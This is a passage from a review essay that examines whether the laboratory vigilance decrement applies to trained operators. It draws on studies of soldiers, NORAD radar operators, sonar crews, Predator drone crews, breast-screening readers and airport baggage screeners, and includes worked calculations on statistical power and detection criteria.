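After about 45 minutes, the students also left more images unopened until the time ran out.

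Doing several tasks at once does not always prevent a decline in performance. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while doing a driving-based tracking task. Some aspects of performance declined within about 12 minutes, and the timing differed between measures, particularly when targets came quickly. The experiment was much shorter than a drone mission, but it gives little reason to assume that being busy protects an operator from the effect of time on task.

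The number of drones can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, the volunteers were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. Smaller changes made little difference.

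Hunt and colleagues did not test whether people got worse over the session, and they point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically. But their result suggests that if a swarm suddenly grows in the third hour of a real watch and its supervisor starts to miss things, the cause could be the extra drones rather than the time on watch.

### The Army's four-hour mission

The Florida researchers tested students on a realistic set of jobs, whereas a US Army experiment tested soldiers on a fairly simple task. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues recruited 22 soldiers but did not specifically look for drone operators. The soldiers sat in a simulator built for crews of the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones and did the task on a tablet, pressing one key when a symbol on a map changed and another when a hostile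 symbol appeared.

The mission consisted of two two-hour halves with a 15-minute break between them. Events occurred 4 times a minute in one half and 19 times a minute in the other. The soldiers had ten minutes of training, and Kelley and colleagues mention no reward for doing well.

On the first day, at the slower rate, accuracy averaged about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes and 88 percent in the next 15. It then stayed at roughly 80 percent for the remaining hour and a half. This 12-point loss, nearly all of it in the first half-hour, is very close to the average curve Teichner drew from laboratory studies. At the faster rate, accuracy averaged about 91 percent and did not reliably decline. Response times for the two rates combined rose from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds by the third quarter-hour.

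This is good evidence that being a soldier does not by itself protect someone from the laboratory decline. It is weaker evidence about the effect of expertise, because the soldiers were nearly as new to this task as students would have been.

The evidence that the soldiers declined more when less was happening is weaker. The decline at the slower rate was barely statistically significant, and the comparison between the two rates was not significant. On the second day, the soldiers' accuracy declined reliably at the faster rate too, but their response times no longer slowed reliably at either rate. Kelley and colleagues contradict themselves about which rate produced slower responses, so only the response times combined across both rates are usable.

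On that second day, the researchers tried two ways of keeping the soldiers alert. One group had to keep a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand while doing the main task. Another wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light into their eyes for five minutes before the mission and again during the break. Neither group did reliably better than a group without either aid. However, after pandemic delays and some technical faults, one group had ten soldiers and the other two had five each, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

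The procedure also tested interruptions unintentionally, because a sound prompted the soldiers every two minutes to rate how hard they were working. Most gave the same rating throughout, and their accuracy still fell on the first day. A prompt that people can answer without thinking probably does little to return their attention to the screen.

### When operators can look away

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, allowed the kinds of distractions that laboratory researchers usually remove. Participants could bring books and phones, and each had a second screen with internet access. They sat in groups of three in a mock command centre and could talk, although each ran a separate mission.

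Hart's 30 participants each supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours. Their average age was 23, and 43 percent had military experience. They received $125, with a $250 gift card for the best performer. Software planned the vehicles' routes and prompted the participant to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. There were only four hidden targets, and one became possible to find at the start of each hour.

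The mission required less than 2 percent of the participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours, but they spent more than 11 percent of their time working with the system, mostly revising plans and ordering searches that nobody had asked for. How often the software prompted them made no clear difference. This extra activity was associated with finding and destroying targets faster, but also with worse tracking of targets already found, which the software did better when left alone. Giving bored supervisors more control might therefore keep them involved but disrupt automation that already works.

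Hart coded video recordings to track the participants' attention. On average they concentrated on the mission for 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22 percent, and did not look at it for the other 44 percent. Although they could win $250, the time they spent concentrating fell between the first and second hours and again in the third, then levelled off.

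Hart called this fall in attention a loss of vigilance, but it is not a vigilance decrement in the usual sense. Only one new target appeared each hour, which was too few to calculate a meaningful detection rate for each part of the mission. Each target also remained available after it appeared, so someone who looked away for a minute could still find it.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the published account of the experiment, also reports that reaction times to system-generated events "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means that people responded faster while paying less attention. The phrase might instead mean that their reactions got worse, so the result is weak evidence either way.

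The best performer spent most of the session attending to the mission, but four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time, according to Mastracchio and colleagues. The runner-up, who did only 1 percent worse than the best performer, took part in a political debate for about two hours. During the debate he turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour, by Hart's count.

Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That seems right for a mission in which targets remain available to be found, but it would be dangerous for someone supervising a fast weapon. If a supervisor spends all day looking away for 60 seconds and then checking the screen for 25, and has 20 seconds to notice a mistaken classification, it will be too late to stop any error that appears in the first 40 seconds of looking away. The supervisor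 would therefore miss errors that appear in 40 of every 85 seconds, or almost half of them. With two minutes to notice each error, the same supervisor could catch them all.

Six of Hart's eight best performers had military experience, a higher proportion than among all participants. This may mean that military training helps people cope with boredom, but with so few people the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Hart did not report whether attention declined more slowly among participants with military experience, which is the comparison most relevant to the critics' argument.

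### How rare the signals were

The simulations differed enormously in how often they gave people something to detect.

| Simulation | Participants | Signals per hour | Change during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and McMenemy | 12 soldiers | 24 targets | Detection 0.4 s slower, hits steady |
| McBride and colleagues | 11 soldiers | 24 targets, half of them friendly | Slower without vibration, accuracy steady |
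| Florida drone simulation | 131 students | 4 or 12 wrong strike recommendations | Strike decisions less accurate, then recovered |
| Kelley and colleagues, first day | 22 soldiers | 240 or 1,140 map events | Accuracy down from 92% to about 80% at the slower rate |
| Hart | 30 people, 43% with military experience | 1 new target | Less time concentrating |

The sentries at Natick never waited much more than ten minutes for a target. The hypothetical automated weapon described earlier makes one lethal error in every 500 four-hour watches, or 2,000 hours. A sentry at Natick would have seen 48,000 targets in that time. Even the more reliable strike software in Florida made a mistake about every 15 minutes. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that events on real drone missions are often rarer than the one every 15 seconds in their quieter condition.

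Frequent signals make an experiment practical because researchers need enough of them to compare the beginning of a watch with the end. But they also give the watcher a reason to think watching is worthwhile, and none of these experiments reproduced months of duty without frequent signals. Hart's came closest, but it had so few targets that it could measure only the decline in attention, not the effect on detection.

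The stakes were just as far from those of real duty. Participants took part for course credit, for a modest payment or as unpaid volunteers, and nobody could die because of a missed target.

The soldiers' results count against a strong version of the critics' case, that the decline occurs mainly in bored students doing unfamiliar tasks. The sentries were trained marksmen doing a recognizably military job, and on average they still slowed down. However, they slowed by only a fraction of a second and missed no more targets than before, which is compatible with the more moderate claim that laboratory studies exaggerate how much performance declines in such work.

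To test that claim, researchers would have to have students and professional operators stand the same watch. Kelley and colleagues caution that trained drone operators might perform differently from the soldiers they tested.

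## Evidence from real military duty

NORAD, the North American air-defence command, is responsible for identifying every aircraft that enters Canadian airspace. Operators at its centre in North Bay, Ontario, take the first step by spotting new aircraft on consoles that display radar returns and transponder signals. In *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, Pigeau and colleagues (1995) looked for a vigilance decrement in this work on real duty, which few researchers have managed to do.

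The operators worked with the live air picture. The researchers injected simulated tracks into it that, according to See, looked exactly like genuine ones. Because the researchers knew when each simulated track appeared, they could measure how long an operator took to notice it. They might not have known when a genuine aircraft's track first became visible.

Pigeau and colleagues concluded that a vigilance decrement can occur in a real task, particularly on the midnight shift, but that it is weaker than those reported from laboratories. Detection times also varied with the geographic area operators were covering, so alertness was not the only factor. According to See, time on task had no overall effect when the analysis included every shift, but the decrement appeared among operators working from midnight to 7 a.m.

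### One result, two readings

See calls this result entirely consistent with laboratory research, while a critic could cite it as evidence that serving operators mostly don't decline. Both readings are possible because a decline on one shift may not be detectable in an average over all shifts. Suppose a centre has three equal shifts, and operators slow by three seconds during the midnight shift but not at all during the other two. The average slowing is one second, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between detections. An analyst might therefore find a clear effect of time on task when testing the midnight shift separately, but none when testing only the average.

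See is right about the direction of the effect, at least at night. But "entirely consistent" goes too far, because students show a decline even when they aren't working at midnight. The critics' reading also has a weakness, because failing to find an overall effect is not the same as measuring an effect of zero. See's account doesn't include the size of the slowing on any shift or how large a decline the study could have missed.

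The reason the decline was weaker than in the laboratory is also unclear. An aircraft that enters a radar picture normally stays there for some time, whereas the double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a second. The FAA's untrained students watched 4 or 8 aircraft for two hours without slowing down, as long as the signal was obvious. If students could have done as well as the operators at North Bay, the display would explain the weaker decline, rather than the operators' training or motivation. Settling this would require testing students on the same consoles.

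The midnight result is ambiguous too. At 6 a.m. an operator has been on watch longer than at 1 a.m., has been awake longer, and is closer to the low point of the body clock. Any of these could slow detection.

The effect of time on task can be separated from that of time of day by changing how long people work without a break while keeping the hour the same. *Attention and Vigilance*, a briefing note on aviation safety, describes a comparison in which air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 minutes of rest than when they alternated 60 minutes of each, especially at times of low alertness such as the night. Both schedules contain the same total amount of work, so the difference probably comes from the length of each unbroken spell. This suggests that time on task matters at night, and that people are more vulnerable to it when they are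 already sleepy. A motivated operator might therefore hold off the decrement during the day but not at night.

### Missed submarines over the Bay of Biscay

The wartime radar patrols pose a problem for critics who doubt that the laboratory decrement applies to motivated operators, because the observers had strong reasons to stay alert and still missed U-boats. The strength of this evidence depends on the records made at the time.

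See says only that the observers missed the blips more and more often. Canadian defence researchers Arrabito, Abel and Lam (2007) write in their review, *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, that observers missed blips after only about 30 minutes on watch, and that Mackworth's experiment confirmed an analysis of detections from real operations.

Detection records couldn't directly show what share of U-boats the observers missed, because nobody on the aircraft knew how many were within range. At best, an analyst could count the contacts made at different points in the watch and assume that U-boats were equally likely to come into range at any of them. That assumption may be fair over hundreds of patrols, but it would be wrong if aircraft usually crossed the water with the most U-boats early in the watch.

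Such an analysis also needs many contacts. If observers made 12 contacts in their first half-hours on watch and 8 in their second, detection would seem to have fallen by a third, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

Contacts were scarce at some stages of the campaign. According to the Signals Museum, U-boats began to carry receivers that picked up the aircraft's radar, and submerged when they heard an aircraft homing in on them. As a result, patrols sighted very few U-boats by day or night during the winter of 1942 and the early months of 1943. Observers who reported nothing on those patrols may have had nothing to report, and someone could easily mistake the effect of the U-boats' tactics for inattention. However, this countermeasure explains a drop in detections from one season to the next better than a drop within half an hour, since a U-boat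 could hear the radar from the beginning of a watch.

Adams's history begins with operators of wartime air-defence radar, who sometimes failed to report targets that should have been obvious. A thorough check found no fault in the equipment, so people guessed that the operators' attention was waning over long watches. The guess was reasonable, but ruling out the equipment showed only that the operators were missing targets, and they might have missed just as many in the first ten minutes of a watch.

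Lindsley and his associates tested the guess in 1944 with simulated A-scopes, a type of radar screen on which an echo appears as a spike along a line. They found that people could miss more signals over long periods of continuous watching. Adams describes this as experimental verification of what had been seen in the field. It is good evidence that a decline can happen with a wartime display, but it comes from a laboratory, so it doesn't show that the decline occurs on duty.

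Later accounts can overstate the strength of the field evidence. MITRE's *The Watching*, for example, reports that the decline among wartime radar operators was greatest when signals were brief, faint, improbable and simple. Patrol records could hardly have established this, because operators could not record the brightness of signals they missed. The details more likely come from later experiments.

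The patrols are still evidence that motivated people can miss visible signals, but they are much weaker evidence that time on task caused the misses. We also can't tell from them whether the observers' performance declined as steeply as that of the volunteers in Mackworth's clock test.

### Sonar watches

Sonar allows a somewhat better test, because a navy can send one of its own submarines past a ship and note the range at which the operators first report it. *Six Years of Research on Human Factor Problems in ASW* (Mackie, 1964) summarized a programme of such work on anti-submarine warfare (ASW) for the US Navy, in laboratories, training schools, ships and aircraft. Mackie had no doubt that the decrement affected sonar operators, even though he complained in 1987 that laboratory tasks were esoteric.

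He reported that the decrement occurred in the first few minutes of a sonar watch. On average, operators detected about 20 percent fewer of the signals that they could readily detect when fully alerted. He also noted that people often reported different detection ranges for routine and alerted searches in actual operations.

Both findings compare operators who expected a target with operators who didn't, rather than the end of a watch with the beginning. Someone who has just heard that a submarine is nearby may report a fainter echo because they require less evidence. In a 1967 simulated sonar task described by Arrabito and colleagues, people detected substantially more signals when told to report anything that resembled a target than when told to report only what they were certain of. Alerted operators may also know where to look. By Mackie's figures, having to search the whole screen instead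 of the area around a probable bearing reduced detections by about 13 percent, and this reduction is present from the first minute of a watch. Much of the 20 percent loss may therefore be unrelated to time on task.

Equipment settings could also explain some missed submarines. When one ship's sonar operators switched from their preferred screen settings to those Mackie's team had found to be best, their detection improved by 3 decibels. That is a large gain, since only about 4.5 decibels separate an echo that operators detect 10 percent of the time from one they detect 90 percent of the time. A badly adjusted screen hides echoes at the start of a watch as well as the end, and an equipment inspection might not reveal the problem because the equipment still works.

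Mackie wrote that sonar operators could spend hundreds of hours on watch without a target, and that weaknesses in their performance often went unnoticed for months or even years. Exercises made operators look better than they were because a submarine was typically present, so crews expected to find one and had no opportunity to raise a false alarm. Mackie worried most about the unknown number of detectable targets that nobody noticed.

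More than 40 years later, Arrabito and colleagues wrote that data on sonar detection performance were not available. Military organizations often classify their recordings of sonar signals. Watches lasted two to three hours on helicopters and eight to twelve hours on ships and submarines, much longer than almost any laboratory session. Days or weeks could pass without a target. Sonar operators must also compare what they hear with a remembered sound, which meets one of Parasuraman's two conditions for a loss of sensitivity. The job therefore seems likely to produce a decline, but nobody has published a measurement of its size on routine watches.

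### Night work and lost sleep

Several studies of serving personnel have found large losses of alertness without showing that time on task was responsible. The clearest example is *Caffeine Maintains Vigilance and Improves Run Times During Night Operations* (McLellan, Kamimori and colleagues, 2005), which tested 31 Special Forces soldiers on an observation task that their unit's training staff had helped to design.

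The soldiers sat or lay 175 to 200 metres from a lit building façade for 90 minutes and wrote down everything that happened there. A "terrorist" might draw back a curtain, light a cigarette or lead out a hostage. One such event occurred in each 15-minute period. A soldier could earn one point for recording its time, one for its place and one for an accurate description, so the maximum score for the six events was 18.

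The 31 soldiers did the task once in the evening and twice during a night without sleep, starting at 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. Before each night watch, 16 of them chewed gum containing 200 milligrams of caffeine and the other 15 chewed a placebo. The placebo group's average score fell from 77 percent in the evening to 54 percent in the 2 a.m. watch and 51 percent in the 4 a.m. watch. The caffeine group's average stayed at about 77 percent.

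A loss of 23 points is more than twice the average decline on Teichner's curve, and it affected elite soldiers doing realistic work. But every watch lasted 90 minutes, and McLellan and colleagues compared an evening watch with night watches, not the start of a watch with its end. The loss therefore reflects the lack of sleep and the time of night. An equal decline during all three watches would not show in these scores.

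Six events were also too few to show much about how performance changed within a watch. Each 15-minute block had only one event, which was the same for all the soldiers, and some events were probably easier to notice than others. A man walking back and forth on a roof is more conspicuous than one who appears briefly at a window. Low scores in the last block could therefore mean either that the soldiers' attention had declined or that the event was hard to notice.

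The benefit of caffeine suggests that the main problem was low alertness. Caffeine withdrawal may have contributed, since most of the soldiers were regular users and had consumed none since breakfast. The soldiers also differed greatly in how well they coped. In the placebo group, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 15 points in the evening to 29 on the first night watch. In shooting tests the next morning, both groups' accuracy with an assault weapon was still 100 percent. But when they had only a few seconds to hit a target with a pistol, both groups scored significantly lower than the evening before, with or without caffeine. A commander who tested them only with the assault weapon could have concluded that they were fit to keep watch.

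Performance can fall even further in longer operations. For *Sustained Military Operations and Cognitive Performance*, Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016) searched 589 records for field studies of soldiers who had worked for at least 36 hours with little or no sleep, and found only 7 that were suitable. Soldiers made almost 25 percent fewer correct detections on a vigilance test after one 53-hour course, and about 60 percent fewer after an 84-hour exercise in which they slept for seven hours in total. These results again compare rested people with exhausted ones, and a shorter watch would do little for someone who mainly needs sleep.

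### Predator crews

Armed drone crews are closer to the supervisors of automated weapons, because they spend long shifts monitoring a largely automated aircraft. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) reports on 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. They were flying Predator drones on missions supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and might have had to release weapons.

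Shifts were scheduled to last eight and a half hours. Before and after one shift, each person took a ten-minute test, pressing a button whenever numbers appeared on a small display. Average reaction times were 10.9 percent slower after the shift, and people on the night shift slowed the most. The slowest tenth of responses lengthened by 17.8 percent and the fastest tenth by 7.1 percent.

Thompson and colleagues attributed the change to more frequent lapses of attention rather than a general slowing, but their results don't clearly support this. The number of lapses, which they defined as responses longer than half a second, did not rise reliably during the shift, and even the fastest responses became slower.

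The time between the two tests varied because people finished work when the mission allowed. Thompson and colleagues considered this interval, among other factors, as a predictor of a person's reaction time after the shift. Their final equation included the person's reaction time before the shift and the type of shift (day, evening or night), but not the interval. Time of day may therefore have mattered more than the number of hours worked, but an effect of hours would have been hard to find with only 28 people and shifts of similar length.

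Two-thirds of the participants rated their boredom as moderate or worse, including 92 percent of the pilots. People who scored higher on a boredom questionnaire reacted more slowly both before and after the shift, but they did not slow down more than others during it. Boredom may not have caused the slower reactions, since tired people could both react slowly and find the work tedious.

The reaction test also had little in common with the mission. A 10.9 percent increase in simple reaction time is only a few hundredths of a second, which would rarely matter to someone watching a road from the air. The test did not measure whether crews miss more vehicles or people late in a shift, which would be more useful to know.

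A study by Barnes and Matz (1998), cited by Thompson and colleagues, came closer by comparing Army drone operators on flights of 8 to 10 hours with operators on 3-hour flights. Operators on the longer flights were significantly worse at detecting and recognizing targets at night, while night made no difference on the shorter flights. This resembles the NORAD result, in that neither night nor time on duty was enough on its own to impair performance, though people on longer flights may also have been awake for longer. The operators nevertheless preferred longer turns at the controls, which they felt gave them a better understanding of the tactical situation. Shorter turns also mean more handovers, and several military drones have crashed or suffered other mishaps during a handover or because of one.

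After the first Predator study, the squadron changed its schedule to six days on and three off, with a new shift each month. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators for *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers* (2008) and found that fatigue had hardly changed. Nearly half reported enough daytime sleepiness to meet a diagnostic threshold. The researchers simulated other schedules, found none that would work better, and concluded that the squadron had too few people to give its crews time to recover. The survey was voluntary, so the most exhausted crew members may have been the most likely to respond.

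If these crews are typical, critics who say that real operators are better trained and more motivated than student volunteers overlook the serious disadvantage that operators may also be much more tired. Field studies that find a loss of performance on duty therefore have to establish what caused it, but most of their comparisons change several possible causes at once.

| Comparison | Time on task | Hours awake | Time of day |
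|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD operators, early and late in the midnight shift | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Special Forces soldiers, evening and night watches | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Predator crews, before and after a shift | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Controllers, 20-minute and 60-minute spells at the same hour | Differs | Same | Same |

A unit could separate the effect of time on task from that of time awake by staggering its watches. Suppose two operators get up at the same time, but one starts watch at midnight and the other at 3 a.m. At 4 a.m. they have been awake equally long, but the first has been on watch for four hours and the second for one. A difference in what they detect would be due to time on task.

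### How many signals a field study needs

Even a well-designed field study can fail because it has too few signals. Suppose researchers want to know whether detection falls from 85 percent early in the watch to 75 percent late in it. They want an 80 percent chance of finding the fall if it is real (80 percent power), and they accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, the number of signals they need in each period is approximately

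*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. For a fall from 0.85 to 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 signals in each period. A study with far fewer signals would usually miss the fall.

| Signals in each period | Chance of finding a fall from 85% to 75% |
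|---|---|
| 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 250 | 80% |

A study with 40 signals in each period would fail to detect a real ten-point decline four times out of five. If its operators caught 34 of the 40 signals in both periods, that wouldn't show that experienced operators' detection doesn't decline. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points either way, so the true decline could be larger than the laboratory average.

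Showing that operators decline less than students is even harder. If detection among air-defence crews fell only from 85 to 82 percent, researchers would need about 2,400 signals in each period to have the same chance of finding the decline.

The formula also assumes that the signals are independent. Three misses by a drowsy operator within ten minutes are closer to one observation than to three, so a real study might need more signals than the formula gives. Testing the same operators early and late in a watch helps because it removes the effect of stable differences between people.

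Real duty almost never produces that many signals. The hypothetical weapon described earlier makes one lethal error every 2,000 hours. Collecting 500 errors, half from each part of the watch, would take a million hours, or more than a century at a single post staffed around the clock. Researchers would also have to identify every error the supervisor missed.

Practical restrictions add to the difficulty. Thompson and colleagues could test Predator crews only when it did not interfere with combat missions, so the intervals between tests varied. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026), an article in *Human Factors*, aims to give researchers practical guidance on the methodological problems of working in such settings. The field still needs this guidance more than 60 years after the first doubts about laboratory research, which helps to explain why there are so few studies like the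 NORAD one.

### Injecting targets into a live watch

Injected targets solve the main problem, because researchers know exactly which ones an operator missed. At two targets an hour, researchers would have their 500 signals after 250 hours, or about 63 four-hour watches. But targets would appear 4,000 times as often as the hypothetical weapon makes an error.

Injecting artificial signals could change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. Mackie reported in 1964 that adding them made operators more likely to detect rare real signals, and he recommended it as a remedy for the decrement. In a 1994 experiment by Mackie and others, described by Arrabito and colleagues, people watching a visual display for sonar targets detected more targets, and detected them faster, when artificial signals were injected. A study that injects many targets may therefore find little decline partly because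 the injected targets reduce it. That effect would be useful to a commander, but the study would underestimate the decline in units that don't inject targets.

Injected targets also test only the kind of error that they imitate. The tracks injected at North Bay measured how quickly operators noticed a new aircraft. To find out whether air-defence operators notice when software has mistaken an airliner for a missile, researchers would have to inject mistaken classifications and make sure that nobody fired in response. Mackie wanted the officers on watch, rather than other members of the sonar team, to control the signals and monitor the results. If operators can tell from a colleague's manner that a test is coming, the test no longer measures how they keep an ordinary watch.

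False alarms are harder to measure than misses. If an operator at North Bay reported a track that the researchers had not injected, the operator could have been mistaken or could have seen a real aircraft. Without a reliable count of false alarms, researchers can't tell a loss of sensitivity from growing caution about reporting.

A lower injection rate would disturb the watch less and could still produce an answer. If a unit injected one target at a random moment in each four-hour watch, a post staffed around the clock would receive six targets a day and reach 500 in 83 days. Detecting a 3-point decline would take ten posts about 80 days. The targets would still be far more common than real errors, but operators would go for hours without one. Airports already do something similar on a large scale by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags.

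## Evidence from civilian professionals

Airports and breast-screening services employ trained staff whose decisions have real consequences, and they keep records of what those staff missed. Military units usually lack such records. Airports plant the threats themselves, and screening services learn of missed cancers when women develop symptoms. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but knew of only four done in real working conditions. Two were of radar operators, including the NORAD study, one was of baggage screeners and one of breast-screening staff.

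### A million mammograms

In England, two specialist readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If attention fades during a batch, both will be least alert for the same women, the ones at the end.

In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy, having the second reader go through the batch backwards. Their trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. They recalled about 4.1 to 4.2 percent of women either way.

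This result is weak evidence about the decline itself. Suppose that each of two readers catches 85 percent of cancers in the first half of a batch and 75 percent in the second, and that their misses are independent. Together they would catch 95.75 percent if they read the batch in the same order and 96.25 percent if they read it in opposite orders. That gain is about one extra cancer in 20,000 women, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of one in 2,000.

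As first readers worked through 40 cases in a batch, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, their cancer detection rate hardly changed, while the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent.

The 2024 analysis tracked readers for longer by joining batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute break between them. It also used three years of follow-up to identify cancers that screening had missed. It covered 1,069,566 women, with up to 200 examined in a row, which takes most readers more than two hours.

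| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no statistically significant change in the share of cancers they found. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to 28,400 recalls. The pattern held regardless of the order readers worked in or the length of their sessions, so differences between the women or between the readers probably don't explain it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that the prediction from laboratory studies was wrong for this job.

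That conclusion is better supported for the first half-hour than for the second hour. The researchers estimated that the odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2 percent for every five women examined, with a margin of error from a 0.6 percent fall to a slight rise. Over 40 women, the loss is about 2 percent, and at most about 5 percent. A reader who started by catching 80 percent of cancers and lost ten percentage points, as on Teichner's curve, would find an eighth fewer. The data therefore rule out an average laboratory decline over the first 40 women. Over 200 women, however, the estimated loss is about 8 percent and could be as much as 21 percent.

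The readers seem to have become more cautious about recalling women rather than less able to see cancers. If their ability to tell cancers from normal scans stays constant while false recalls fall from about 3.9 to 2.4 percent, as they did here, standard signal detection formulas predict that a reader who catches 81 percent of cancers would then catch about 75 percent. That loss is close to the estimate for 200 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers may avoid most of it because they recall women on such slight signs that hardly any of the women they stop recalling have cancer.

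The English researchers contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, in which readers found 5 percent fewer cancers and made 19 percent fewer false recalls after 100 cases. But the English estimate for 100 women is a 4 percent drop in cancers found, so both studies may have found the same slight shift, with readers becoming more reluctant to recall women.

Mammograms also allow a rough comparison between the laboratory and real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that earlier researchers found something like a vigilance decrement when people read test sets of X-rays, including mammograms, in the laboratory. This supports the critics, since the images were similar to those in real work and the clearest difference was that no patient depended on the result. But some test sets contained far more abnormal images than a real batch does, which could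 also change how readers behave.

Cancer screening resembles military watchkeeping in that signals are rare and separated by long runs of normal images, but the two tasks have little else in common. Screening readers look at each image for as long as they like and rest when they choose, and a colleague examines the same images. They also don't face an adversary trying to avoid detection, as a military watchkeeper may.

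### Threat images at airports

Baggage screeners have less freedom because they face a queue and have limited time for each bag. They also look for items that someone may have tried to hide. European rules let them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, thinks this limit probably comes from vigilance research rather than from studies of screeners.

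Airports project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays of about 1 to 4 percent of real bags. The system records whether screeners spot each one and tells them straight away. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez used these records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes at one airport. Detection did not fall overall. But when screeners handled more than 5.4 X-ray images a minute, they caught 94 percent of the threats at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

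Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer sessions in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, with 20 seconds to decide about each bag. As a session went on, detection held steady at low and average workloads but fell at high workloads. Screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

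The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. Those still working after 50 minutes therefore probably felt most alert, which would hide some of the decline. The link with workload is also hard to interpret, because Buser and colleagues measured workload as images screened per minute, which depends on how much the screener rushes as well as on the queue.

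A much larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 threat images seen by 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. Detection fell during sessions of about 20 minutes at ordinary workloads too, and fell faster when the workload was high.

The decline was small. If threats were spread evenly over a 20-minute session, the model implies that the odds of detection fell by about 8 percent from beginning to end, so a screener who started at 90 percent detection would finish at about 89 percent. Working in a quiet room instead of at the noisy checkpoint raised the odds by about 11 percent, and differences between individual screeners were larger than that. The airport's system did not record false alarms, so the decline could mean that screeners became either less willing to report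 threats or less able to recognize them.

These detection rates come from projected images of threats and may be a poor guide to how many real weapons get through. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which screeners missed more than 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives. Those testers were trying to get past the screeners, whereas projected threats are not deliberately concealed. Buser also cites a study in which a third of projected threats looked unrealistic, so screeners might learn to recognize the projection instead of the weapon. But she found that scores on projected threats could validly measure how well screeners detect real ones, provided that each screener has seen about 100 projected threats. The scores are probably better for comparing the start of a session with its end than for estimating the overall detection rate.

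### Missing rare targets from the start

Airports inject simulated threats both to measure detection and to counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect can be present from the first minute of a watch.

One cause is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. The other is that they demand more evidence before reporting a target, which can be a reasonable response to rarity. If a watcher wants to make as few errors as possible and considers a miss no worse than a false alarm, the best response criterion is

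c = ln[(1 − *P*) / *P*] / d′

where *P* is the prevalence, or the share of events that are signals, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a watcher with a d′ of 2.68, the starting value in the earlier example of a watcher who catches 85 percent of signals.

| Prevalence | Best criterion, c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 70% | 1.5% |
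| 1% | 1.71 | 35% | 0.1% |

This watcher never tires or loses concentration, yet misses nearly two-thirds of signals when only one event in 100 is a signal. A higher stake in avoiding misses can offset this effect. If the watcher considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1 percent prevalence would return to zero, and the watcher would again catch 91 percent of signals. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why someone can watch attentively and still miss rare signals.

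Buser's laboratory experiment with professional screeners separated the effect of how rare threats are from the effect of time on task. The screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the researchers varied how common threats were. Screeners showed the usual prevalence effect, but performance did not decline over the hour in either group. As time passed, they became less inclined to report a threat but no worse at telling threats from harmless objects. The breaks made no difference to performance, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

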